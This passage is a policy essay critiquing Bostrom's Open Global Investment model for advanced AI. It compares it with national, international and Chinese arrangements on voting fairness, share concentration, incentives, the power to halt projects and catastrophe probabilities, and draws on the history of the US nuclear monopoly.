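Bostrom's alternative is Open Global Investment, in which one or more private companies develop advanced AI under government regulation and sell shares as widely as possible, including to citizens and governments of rival states. The host government promises not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. Bostrom wrote that the situation at the time already roughly resembled this model, and Anthropic's listing has since brought it closer. In a preface to a later version, he says that he wants people to compare the model with others and is not very strongly convinced of it.

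Bostrom's main argument about fairness is that an American national project would exclude everyone outside the United States. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, if one person has everything. If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, so wide investment would be slightly more equal. Taxes on the profits would spread the benefits further.

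This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a state project must be more inclusive. But a state project does look more inclusive if we measure how many people it takes to form a majority. If every American had an equal vote in the national project, a majority would take about 174 million people. The richest 1% of people, about 82 million, own almost half of the world's wealth, and shares are even more concentrated than wealth. If they owned just over half the shares in a private project, they could outvote everyone else on Earth.

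If a $1 trillion company were divided equally among everyone alive, each person's share would be worth about $120. A Kenyan farmer who could spare that much could buy her equal share of the votes, but an investor with $12 million could buy 100,000 times as many. Feldman thought participation was fair only if people had equal votes that nobody could sell, and shares fail both conditions by design. It is also strange to ask people to pay for a say in whether someone else may risk their lives.

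Voting rights could be even more unequal than ownership. Bostrom imagines special shares with 1,000 votes each, some of them for founders. If 1% of the shares were special and the rest had one vote each, the holders of the special shares would have 91% of the votes. His numbers are only an illustration, but Anthropic's founders do control a majority of the votes on general matters.

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and pension funds could also buy shares on their behalf. He is probably right that this is better than a national project that ignores foreigners. But the Kenyan farmer would still gain only a little, and a government that negotiated with Kenya could do more for her even if she owned no shares.

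Widely spread owners should be more cautious than the company itself, as in the threshold model, but they could also make the company harder to stop. Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so that they will resist confiscation, and they might resist an expensive safety order as well. He suggests putting data centres in several countries to make seizure harder, but this would also make it harder for the host government to shut them down in an emergency.

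One of Bostrom's technical suggestions might give people abroad, through their governments, a power that no national project is likely to offer them. Data centres would run only while they received coded messages from a minimum number of countries. If 15 countries held keys and the centres needed six messages, any ten countries could stop them by withholding theirs. Bostrom proposes this to protect foreign investors from an American seizure, but countries could also use it to halt a dangerous training run.

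### A new owner and the same danger

The options differ more in who controls the project than in how dangerous it is.

| Option | Citizens' authority | People abroad | Incentives | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project with contractors | Strong only if voters know the risk and approve it | No vote | Military advantage, prestige and careers | The government can stop its own project; nobody else can |
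| Passive 5% stake | No more than before | None | Profit, which the state now shares | Unchanged |
| China's arrangement | Citizens cannot remove the government | None | Profit and the party's aims | Strong, but only for the party-state |
| International authority | Through national governments | Through their own governments | Less reason to race if every capable state joins | The authority, unless a state seizes its plants |
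| Open Global Investment | Through the host government's regulation | Those who can buy shares | Profit, for more widely spread owners | The host government, and foreign states if they hold keys |

A change of owner does not by itself change the risk. Suppose five companies are each about to run a project with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone. The total chance of catastrophe is about 4.9%. If the government buys all five companies and lets the projects continue, the total is still 4.9%, because the same engineers are training the same models. If it cancels four of the projects, the total falls to 1%, but a law could have cancelled them without any purchase. If a rival state then responds to the merger by starting an extra project at the same risk, the total rises to about 2%.

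The US government's nuclear monopoly of 1946 kept bombs out of private hands but did not keep their number down. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 31,255 nuclear weapons in 1967. In December 1949 the federal government had the plutonium plant in Washington state release radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside, apparently to learn how to detect Soviet plants from the air. It did not tell the people who lived there until 1986. General Electric operated the plant, but the federal government owned it and wanted the experiment.

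Private ownership of the bomb might well have been worse, because several firms might have sold weapons to anyone who could pay. The state monopoly prevented that. Public ownership of AI could similarly reduce the danger if the government used it to stop competing projects, guard the models against theft or wait for better evidence of safety. Anyone who proposes nationalisation to improve safety therefore needs to say which of these the government would do, and why it would keep doing them when a rival seemed to be catching up.
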